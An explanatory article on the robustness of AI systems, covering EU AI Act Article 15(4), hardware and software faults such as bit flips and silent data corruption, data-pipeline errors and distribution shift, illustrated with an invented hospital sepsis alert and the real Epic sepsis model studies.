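# Robustness of AI systems to faults and changing environments, and the regulation of systems that keep learning

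## What robustness means, and what the law asks for

The robustness of an AI system is its ability to maintain a stated level of performance despite unintended disturbances. The disturbance may be a dead server, a bug in an update, a corrupted column of data, a change in the people the system serves, or a user doing something the designers didn't expect. Engineers worried about most of these long before machine learning, which adds two difficulties. A model can lose accuracy when conditions differ from those in its training data, even if every component is working. Some systems also keep learning after release, so they may come to differ from the version that passed testing.

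In the European Union, robustness is also a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 15(4) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out the requirement in three short subparagraphs. They are easier to understand with some engineering vocabulary and an example.

### An invented sepsis alert

In this example, a hospital group with 100,000 admissions a year uses software to watch for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. The hospital group and all its figures are invented. The software reads vital signs and lab results from the patient record and passes them to a model, which computes a risk score. When the score crosses a threshold, the software alerts the ward.

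Sepsis affects 5% of admissions, or 5,000 patients. The alert has a sensitivity of 90% (the share of true cases it flags) and a specificity of 80% (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged). A year then looks like this:

| Invented figures | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| No sepsis | 19,000 | 76,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 23,500 | 76,500 | 100,000 |

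Because far more patients are free of sepsis than have it, false alerts outnumber true ones by about four to one. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the alert works. The alert classifies 80.5% of admissions correctly, but a broken alert that never fires would classify 95% correctly. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would therefore see the figure rise when its alert broke down.

### From fault to failure

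Much of the standard vocabulary for breakdowns in the field of dependable computing comes from a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, whether perceptible to users or hidden, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

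A unit mix-up in the sepsis alert shows how a fault can lead to a failure. Doctors measure lactate in the blood as a sign of severe sepsis. The alert's import software treats every lactate value as milligrams per decilitre without checking the unit. The missing check is a fault from the first day, but it stays dormant while the laboratory happens to use that unit. Two years later, the laboratory buys new analysers and starts reporting in millimoles per litre, which gives numbers about nine times smaller. A worrying result that used to arrive as 36 now arrives as 4, and the software stores it as 4 milligrams per decilitre, a healthy value. The fault is now active, and the stored number is an error, as is the risk score the model computes from it. Many patients still score above the alert threshold because they have fever and low blood pressure, but for some the score stays just below it and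 the system fails to alert the ward.

Laprie's slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, call the step from a fault to an error "activation", the spread of errors "propagation", and the step from a failure to a further fault "causation". In the last step, a missing alert is a fault in the larger system of staff and software because the ward has come to rely on the alert. A doctor wrongly assumes the patient is stable, and treatment starts late.

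A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so an investigator could blame the missing check, the laboratory's switch, or a contract that never obliged the laboratory to announce such changes. Avižienis and colleagues treat the missing check as a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm. What counts as internal depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An engineer can draw it freely, but a lawyer has much less freedom because they have to say which company owed which duty.

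Their definition of failure also has two branches. A service can fail because it breaks its specification, or because the specification did not describe the job properly. The second kind of failure is hard to rule out with a learned model, because the training data serve as much of the specification and nobody has written down everything they imply.

In this vocabulary, each of the 500 missed patients is a failure, because wrong service reached a user. But the hospital accepted about 500 misses a year when it accepted a sensitivity of 90%. Avižienis and colleagues have a separate term, dependability failure, for when service failures over a period become too frequent or too severe. If the unit mix-up lowers sensitivity to 80% (again an invented figure), misses double to 1,000, but the hospital has to count them to detect the change, because no single missed patient proves that anything has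 changed. In the same paper, Avižienis and colleagues therefore want a specification to state how often and how badly a system may fail "for specified classes of faults and a given use environment".

### Models, systems, and systems that learn

The unit mix-up did not change the model, which processed the number it received as it had learned to. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out that machine-learning research mostly develops and tests models, while the AI Act (apart from its separate rules for general-purpose models) regulates whole systems, including sensors, databases, user interfaces and the software that prepares inputs and processes outputs. An excellent benchmark score for a model therefore does not show whether the system around it is robust.

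Some disturbances reach the model even when no component is defective. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that upgrades to a new X-ray machine, which changes how the images look. For the sepsis alert, the shift might come from a new cancer ward, whose patients run fevers for reasons other than sepsis.

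An intruder who deliberately altered the lactate values would produce the same error and the same failure as the laboratory's innocent switch. The AI Act separates the two cases by intention. Article 15(4) covers unintended disturbances, and Article 15(5) covers attacks such as poisoning the training data. The Act partly invented this distinction. As Nolte and colleagues note, machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, and the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 counts unintentional events among cyber threats.

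Systems also differ in how they change. A locked system's model stays the same until the provider issues a new version. With periodic retraining, the provider updates the model at intervals on newly collected data and usually tests it before release; the sepsis model might get a new version every six months. In online learning, the model updates continually from the data that arrive in use, so each discharged patient's recorded diagnosis could slightly change the next patient's score. That diagnosis is a label, an outcome recorded as true and used to train the model.

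The older engineering vocabulary fits the first two arrangements. Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's life into development, which ends when the system has passed its acceptance tests, and use. They class every modification during use as maintenance, which they treat as a development process, so a retrained sepsis model goes through development again. Under online learning, development never ends, so there is no obvious time to run the acceptance tests.

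### The three subparagraphs of Article 15(4)

Article 15 (as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) opens by requiring high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, must meet this requirement. The deployer, here the hospital, must use the system according to its instructions. Those instructions must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them, so they would have to include the invented figures of 90% and 80%.

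The first subparagraph of Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", which is hard to reconcile with "appropriate". The subparagraph covers disturbances inside the system and in its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It also requires technical measures, such as a unit check in the import software, and organisational ones, such as an agreement that the laboratory announces its changes.

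The Act does not define errors, faults or inconsistencies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added definitions for two categories of smaller company, but left these three terms undefined. The dependability vocabulary helps only partly, because it treats a fault as the cause of an error, whereas the Act lists the two side by side. "Inconsistency" presumably means that two parts of a system, or two sources of data, disagree. On that reading, the lactate mix-up is all three. A court might not mind the overlap, since a broad list covers more cases, but someone who has to test the system is worse off because the Act does not say which disturbances to try or how severe to make them.

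The preamble offers some help, though recitals explain the articles and are not strictly binding. Recital 75, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds "unexpected situations" to the list, which could cover the new cancer ward. It also gives the aim as preventing or minimising "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour". That is closer to what engineers call a failure than to what they call a fault, because it concerns the system's output.

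Under the second subparagraph, robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Redundancy means having more than one way to get the same job done. The word "may" leaves the provider free to choose another method. A backup for the sepsis alert could be a simple score that nurses work out by hand. A fail-safe plan, as Recital 75 explains it, lets the system safely interrupt its own operation when it detects certain anomalies or is operating outside predetermined boundaries. For example, the alert could switch itself off when a day's lactate values look implausible. It would also have to show the ward that it is off, because staff could otherwise take its silence to mean that no patient has sepsis.

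The third subparagraph covers systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market or enter service, though it is unclear how far that phrase extends. It addresses feedback loops, in which a system's outputs change the data it later receives, is tested on or learns from. Providers must develop such systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing ...". They must also address any loops that arise with suitable mitigation measures.

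Suppose the sepsis alert learns online. When it fires, a doctor orders blood cultures, examines the patient more closely, and records a diagnosis of sepsis. When it misses a mild case, the patient may recover on antibiotics prescribed for something else, and the record shows no sepsis. The model then learns from that record that similar patients do not have sepsis, and scores the next one lower. This problem starts with the 500 cases the alert misses each year, and the hospital's own records would not show it.

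The 2026 amendment also addresses these loops. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, where that is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful biases. For deployers of high-risk systems, the European Union added the words "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The processing is subject to safeguards, and the article does not require deployers to look for biases.

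### Standards, assessment and dates

The Act's goal, that a system be "as resilient as possible", is too vague to test against. EU product law leaves the detail, such as performance levels and test methods, to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A conformity assessment establishes, before sale, whether a system meets the goal. Depending on the product and the route, the provider carries it out alone or brings in a notified body, an officially designated independent assessor. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal has cited it, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Without a standard, the provider has to argue from the text of the Act alone. Providers are now in this position on robustness, because the only harmonised standard so far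 concerns quality management, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

The missing standards are one reason why the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. In the July amendment the European Union cited late standards and late national authorities, and set two new dates for the high-risk rules, Article 15 among them:

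- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

The sepsis alert would almost certainly count as a medical device, which puts it in the second group. Both dates are fixed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026), a lawyers' note, stresses that neither date depends on the standards being ready and advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

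If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. After such a change, all the duties apply. A sepsis alert that reached the market in July 2028 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years if its maker made no significant design changes. Systems for public authorities follow a separate rule, which could matter to a public hospital.

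For medical devices, even the content of the duty may change. The amendment requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws that protect people at least as well may replace Articles 9 to 15. Parliament's health committee wants to go further. On 3 December 2026, it backed removing requirements that duplicate the medical device rules and asked the Commission for tailored rules on medical AI, as reported in Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. It also proposed that certain device updates should no longer require a complete new conformity assessment. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies with an interest in independent testing, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The committee's vote does not change the law yet.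 If its position becomes law, the sepsis alert maker's robustness duties may come from a medical device act instead of Article 15(4).

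## Faults in hardware, software and data pipelines

A fault in an AI system can occur in the chips that do the arithmetic, the software that runs the model, or the data pipeline, which is the chain of programs that collects and prepares the model's inputs. Faults that stop the system are easy to notice, but those that leave it running with wrong outputs that look normal are much harder to find.

### Bit flips

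A computer stores each number as a row of bits, and a bit flip changes one of them from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Cosmic radiation, low voltage and shrinking transistors can all cause bit flips, according to *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware errors during training. The damage depends largely on which bit flips.

The weights of a neural network (the numbers it has learned) are usually floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. The 32-bit format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and for ordinary numbers the value is

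value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of zero and a stored exponent of 126, since 2^(126−127) is 0.5. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128, which makes the stored exponent 254 and the weight 2^127.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

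The top exponent bit is 0 in every number between -2 and 2, which includes most weights, so flipping it nearly always makes the weight enormous. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, also has eight exponent bits and therefore has the same problem. Another 16-bit format, float16, has only five exponent bits, so the same flip causes a smaller increase, turning 0.5 into 32,768.

The effect of an error in a weight also grows in proportion to the input that the network multiplies by that weight. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) traced some rare but catastrophic failures in a small language model to errors in weights that were all multiplied by the same unusually large input. That input reached about 6, while neighbouring inputs mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same weight error had at least thirty times the effect it would have had with most of those neighbours.

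A corrupted weight can go unnoticed even when its value is absurdly large. Suppose the sepsis model contains the weight that became 1.7 × 10^38. Further arithmetic on it can overflow and produce "not a number", a special value for undefined results. In most programming languages, checking whether this value is greater than the alert threshold returns false. The alert would then never fire, and the only sign to ward staff would be an unusual absence of alerts.

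### Processors that miscalculate

Radiation usually causes a single bit flip in a healthy chip, whereas a defective processor can produce errors for months. Engineers call it silent data corruption when a processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error.

The best-known case comes from Facebook, now Meta. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traced missing files in a database to one core (an independent processing unit) of one processor. Before decompressing a file, the software computed its size using a function that raises numbers to a power. Core 59 computed 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156, although it correctly computed 1.1^52 as 142. As a result, the software treated some files as empty and skipped them. The error did not appear in the machine's logs. Tests across hundreds of thousands of machines then found hundreds of processors with silent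 errors.

Google engineers published their own report on faulty cores, *Cores that don't count*, that year. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), which includes work done at Google, found that defective chips get past factory tests at least ten times as often as the industry's published targets allow.

Training a large language model is especially vulnerable to silent data corruption because thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work on one model for weeks or months. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google estimated such corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, and that Meta attributed six interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3.

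Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, measured the rate at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Over 35 million GPU-hours of training, their detector found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, only three of which caused a visible training failure. The 18 incidents amount to one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs, which is close to Google's estimate.

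At the same rate, a hospital that runs its sepsis alert on a single GPU would wait more than 200 years on average for an incident. But every incident that Lei and colleagues detected came from a lasting defect in a particular GPU, so most hospitals would never have an incident, while one with a defective GPU could have them repeatedly.

Testing chips before use does not remove the risk of faults. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% first appeared after around a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices, partly because many faults appear only with particular input data. In one case, a GPU miscalculated a remainder and the program crashed a few lines later, in correct code. Engineers tend to look for a bug where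 the crash happened, and Zheng and colleagues report that this often wasted days or weeks.

It's less clear how much silent corruption harms the finished model. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 defective machines from a cloud provider, paired each with a healthy one, and trained identical models on both. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the values in one type of computation were wrong, while a few machines made no errors in that test. The errors altered the gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights, by at most about 5% of their size. During initial training, the loss (the model's error on its training data) stayed close to normal, although the weights drifted from those of the model trained on the healthy machine. Most models fine-tuned on defective machines performed about as well as those fine-tuned on healthy ones. On some defective machines, however, the loss suddenly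 jumped, and in some cases the jump ruined the weights.

A normal-looking loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the hardware is sound. The size of the initial error is also a poor guide to its eventual effect on training. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage.

### Fault injection in language models

Defective chips are scarce and erratic, so most researchers use fault injection. They deliberately corrupt a value, usually in software, and compare the result with a run without the fault.

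Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights. The bit was in either a stored weight or an intermediate value computed while the model runs. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and up to 5.01 points on mathematics and programming. The largest fall was on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, where accuracy dropped from 42.4% to 37.4%, a net loss of roughly one correct answer in eight.

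The harm from a bit flip depended on when and where it occurred. Flips in the last three or four blocks of layers did the most harm, because few layers remained after them that could dampen the error. In long answers, a corrupted weight tended to be worse than a corrupted intermediate value, because the model reuses the weight for every word.

A flipped bit can change a model's answer without making it wrong, and how often this happens depends on the task. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped a bit in the data that a server stores for a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every request. The server computes this data once and reuses it, so one flip can affect every request with that prompt. When they flipped the top fraction bit, which can turn 0.5 into 0.75, 13% of the previously correct answers to programming problems changed,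 but 2.3% of the changed answers were wrong. On trivia questions, 0.5% of the previously correct answers changed, and 59% of the changed answers were wrong. A program can be written in many ways and still work, whereas a changed trivia answer usually names something else.

Nearly all the new mistakes were on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway, so they looked like its ordinary ones. Flips of the top exponent bit were much easier to notice because they made the answers incoherent at two of the three positions tested. Outputs can also change without a fault. Grouping requests differently on the server, with no flip, changed 11% of the programming answers but made none of them wrong.

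Agents, language models that act through software tools over several steps, can sometimes recover from an error. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in a single weight, since common error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not two. On a smart-home benchmark, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4% and the average output grew by half, mainly because the model sometimes repeated a single token (a word or piece of a word) until it reached the output limit. On a multi-step benchmark, agents that sent a malformed command to a tool still finished the task in 3% to 26% of runs, depending on the model. In a few cases the agent behaved normally but acted on a wrong number, so checking the command's format would not have caught the error.

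All these rates apply only once a flip has happened, so they don't measure how often a system fails in use. Ma and colleagues also caution that simulated corruption may differ from what defective chips produce.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

A software bug can do similar damage to many users at once, even when the model and the hardware are fine. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three bugs in the software that serves its Claude models degraded the models' answers in August and early September 2025.

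On 5 August, a routing bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer input limit. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the system tended to keep sending a user to the same server.

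On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some other servers, which occasionally produced tokens that made no sense, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.

The cause of the remaining bug went back to December 2024. To write text, a model gives every possible next token a probability and picks among the likely ones. Engineers had noticed that the most probable token was sometimes dropped, because parts of the calculation ran at different precision and ranked different tokens first, so they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. After that, a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.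 The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. In dependability terms, the compiler bug was a dormant fault that the repair activated.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. It says the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were noisy. Even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, a fault in 0.8% of requests would lower a benchmark score by at most 0.8 points. A model that scores 80% on a 500-question benchmark has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of questions alone, which is more than twice as large. The benchmark would also reveal the fault only if its requests passed through the faulty routing. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its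 production systems.

User complaints eventually prompted the investigation. The complaints were confusing because the bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic gives the share of affected requests only for the routing bug, so the full scale of the incident is unclear.

### Data pipelines

The code that chose Claude's tokens depended on the December workaround in a way its engineers didn't know about. Machine-learning systems have many such hidden dependencies. In the classic account, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google pointed out that a learned model mixes its inputs together, so changing one input and retraining the model can change how much it relies on all the others. They also warned about undeclared consumers, which are programs that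 use a model's output without the model owners' knowledge. At the hospital, for example, a bed-planning program might read the sepsis scores. If the provider rescales the scores and adjusts the alert threshold to match, the alert works as before but the bed planning goes wrong.

Often the model itself receives a bad input that looks normal. A simplified sepsis model, with invented weights, shows how this happens:

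z = −4 + 0.05 × lactate + 1.0 × (temperature − 37) + 0.03 × (heart rate − 80)

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Lactate is in milligrams per decilitre and temperature in degrees Celsius, and the system alerts the ward when the score exceeds 0.20. A patient has a temperature of 38.0, a heart rate of 110 and a true lactate of 36. Three different pipeline faults can each suppress the alert:

| Invented case | Lactate the model receives | Risk score | Alert |
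|---|---|---|---|
| Correct input | 36 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Laboratory changes the unit | 4 | 0.13 | No |
| Field missing, software fills in a typical value | 12 | 0.18 | No |
| Stale input, yesterday's result | 10 | 0.17 | No |

Every number in the table could belong to a real patient, so a nurse looking at the screen would have no reason to doubt them. For a sicker patient, with a temperature of 39.5 and a heart rate of 130, the unit error only lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.55, still far above the threshold. Staff would still see correct alerts, and the missing alerts would be for less obvious cases, where they are most useful.

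A local repair can cause a later fault. Suppose an engineer at the hospital notices the low lactate values and multiplies them by nine just before they reach the model. A year later, the provider corrects the import software so that it converts the unit itself. The patient's lactate is then converted twice and reaches the model as 324, a value strange enough for someone to question.

### What checks catch, and what they cost

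A range check rejects impossible values and adds almost no overhead. It would catch a weight of 1.7 × 10^38 or a lactate of 324, but not a weight of 0.75. It can also miss the unit error in the patients for whom the error matters most. Suppose the import software accepts lactate values from 3 to 300. A healthy patient's result now arrives as 1 and is rejected, while the sick patient's 4 is accepted. The sudden increase in rejected results should still lead someone to the cause.

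Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data. It can correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two, but it may miss three, as Yamamoto and Matsuura explain, and some cloud providers leave it off by default because it uses memory and reduces speed. The two ByteDance studies differ on how reliable it is. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of their cases because error correction protects it, whereas Lei and colleagues found a GPU on which a single flipped bit was not caught. Error correction in memory protects only stored numbers, so it can't prevent or correct a processor's miscalculations.

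For calculations, engineers can use checksums. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. If C is the product of matrices A and B, adding up each row of C must give the same result as adding up each row of B first and then multiplying A by those sums. For example:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93.
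- The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums also gives 41 and 93.

If a faulty chip turns the 22 into 23, the first row adds up to 42 and no longer matches its checksum of 41. For large matrices the check adds little computation, because multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications and the check takes only about n². The main difficulty is rounding, since low-precision sums rarely match exactly even when the chip works correctly. Lei and colleagues found that errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for checksums in the 16-bit format to detect them reliably than for 32-bit checksums.

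Repeating a calculation is simpler, but repeating everything roughly doubles the computation. It can also miss a fault if the same chip does the work twice, because the chip may make the same error again. Core 59 at Facebook, for example, gave 0 for 1.1^53 every time. Lei and colleagues reduced the extra computation by repeating only suspicious calculations and by comparing results that training computes twice anyway. With checksums on a sample of operations, their whole detector slowed training by 0.86%. It caught all eight test machines, which had known faults, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, caught two. None of the detector's methods caught every fault on its own.

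Neither technique helps with the lactate values. A checksum confirms that the 4 arrived as the laboratory sent it, and a second computer calculates the same low score, so a duplicate system would miss the patient too. Adding the missing unit check to the import software would fix this. The check takes little computation, but it works only if the laboratory sends a unit with every result.

Fault injection can show whether such a check is missing. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists controlled fault injection in production-like environments among the ways to verify robustness under Article 15. The sepsis alert's provider could give a test copy of the system one day of results in the wrong unit, another with the lactate field empty and a third with the previous day's values, and see whether it raises a warning each time.

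## Changing conditions, people and other systems

A sepsis alert can pass every fault-injection test and still fail because the hospital has changed. The patients may be older than those in the training data, the staff may have stopped reading the alerts, or the laboratory may deliver its results an hour later than before.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians describe distribution shift in terms of X, the inputs, such as a patient's vital signs and lab results, and Y, the true outcome, here whether the patient has sepsis. P(X) is how often each set of inputs occurs, P(Y) is how often sepsis occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of sepsis given a particular set of inputs. The sepsis model's risk score is an estimate of P(Y|X), learned from past patients.

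*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines three pure kinds of shift by what changes and what stays fixed. In the table, P(X|Y) means the inputs typical of patients with sepsis and of those without it.

| Shift | Changes | Stays fixed | Invented example | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | The hospital admits more older patients | Yes |
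| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | More infections in a bad winter | Partly |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | The hospital stops giving preventive antibiotics after some operations, so the same early readings more often mean sepsis | No |

Covariate shift may sound harmless, since the relation that the model learned still holds. It does damage when the model works less well for the patients who become more common. Suppose the sepsis model also takes age as an input, and the share of admissions aged 75 or over rises from a quarter to a half:

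| Invented figures | Admissions | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, under 75 | 75,000 | 3,000 | 94% | 180 |
| Before, 75 and over | 25,000 | 2,000 | 84% | 320 |
| After, under 75 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 94% | 120 |
| After, 75 and over | 50,000 | 4,000 | 84% | 640 |

Misses rise from 500 to 760 and overall sensitivity falls from 90% to about 87%, although the alert works as well as before within each age group.

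The hospital could have worked this out without any new labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method called importance weighting, which reuses the earlier labelled records but weights each one by how much more or less common that kind of patient has become. Older patients went from 25% to 50% of admissions, so each of their records counts double. Younger patients went from 75% to 50%, so each of theirs counts two-thirds. The 320 misses among older patients then become 640, and the 180 among younger patients become 120, which are the correct figures.

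The method depends on P(Y|X) staying the same, and its estimates can be badly wrong otherwise. After the laboratory's switch of units, many patients have a recorded lactate of about 4. Importance weighting would estimate their outcomes from those of past patients with a recorded 4, who were mostly healthy, so the alert would appear to be missing very few cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* points out that most work on estimating performance has assumed a single source of change, whereas new patients and bad data can arrive together.

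Label shift doesn't change the alert's sensitivity of 90% or its specificity of 80%, because patients with and without sepsis look the same as before. But if sepsis doubles to 10% of admissions, the alert misses 1,000 patients with sepsis instead of 500. The share of alerts that are correct rises from 19% to 33%, so a risk score that was right on average is now too low.

A hospital can estimate the new frequency from the number of alerts. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, then

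share of admissions with an alert = 0.9 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7 × p

An alert rate of 27% gives p = 10%. Dolin and colleagues mention a technique of this kind, black box shift estimation, for estimating label shift from unlabelled data. It works only if P(X|Y) has not changed. The alert rate would also be 27% if sepsis had stayed at 5% and a new cancer ward, full of patients with harmless fevers, had lowered specificity to 76%. The hospital therefore can't tell from the alert rate alone whether it needs more vigilance against sepsis or a better model.

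The hospital can't detect pure concept drift until it has labels. Suppose that of 10,000 surgical patients who score just under the alert threshold, 50 used to have sepsis and 150 now do. The readings, the scores and the number of alerts are the same as last year, but 100 more patients with sepsis get no warning. The model's score and anything a label-free monitor computes are functions of X, so their distributions don't change if P(X) doesn't.

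*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested label-free monitors on eleven years of consumer credit data. The monitors reacted strongly when the inputs shifted, but when only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, every monitor gave exactly the same reading as before. The mathematics guaranteed this result, so the experiment mainly demonstrates it. Vendors therefore cannot keep a promise to catch every kind of drift without labels.

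Real shifts rarely fit one category this neatly, and their classification can depend on which inputs the model receives. If the sepsis model receives the cancer diagnosis, the new ward may be a covariate shift, because more patients have an input that the model has already learned to use. If it doesn't, the same fever and heart rate now go with a lower chance of sepsis, so P(Y|X) has changed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) adds that P(X) and P(Y|X) can change together, in which case a remedy for only one of them won't be enough.

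### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a sepsis alert that performed worse than expected in use comes from Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an external validation of Epic's model, meaning a test on patients from outside the data used to develop it. The test covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

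Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%.

Much of the gap between 0.83 and 0.63 may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than from moving the model to a new hospital. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and discarded scores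 from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently. Under Epic's definition, though, a model can score well by predicting when doctors will notice sepsis, which is of little use to doctors who haven't noticed it.

The Michigan result was one of several. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A comparison of nine hospitals, summarised in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Pure label shift could not explain this, because the AUC compares patients who have sepsis with patients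 who don't, and the number in each group doesn't affect it as long as both groups look as they did before. The likelier explanation, which the researchers suggest, is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems very sick patients have.

Then the pandemic changed the hospitals' patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after. Part of that rise occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left them with patients who were sicker on average. But the cancellations can't explain why the total number of alerts per day rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of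 Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. However, the hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit patients with COVID-19.

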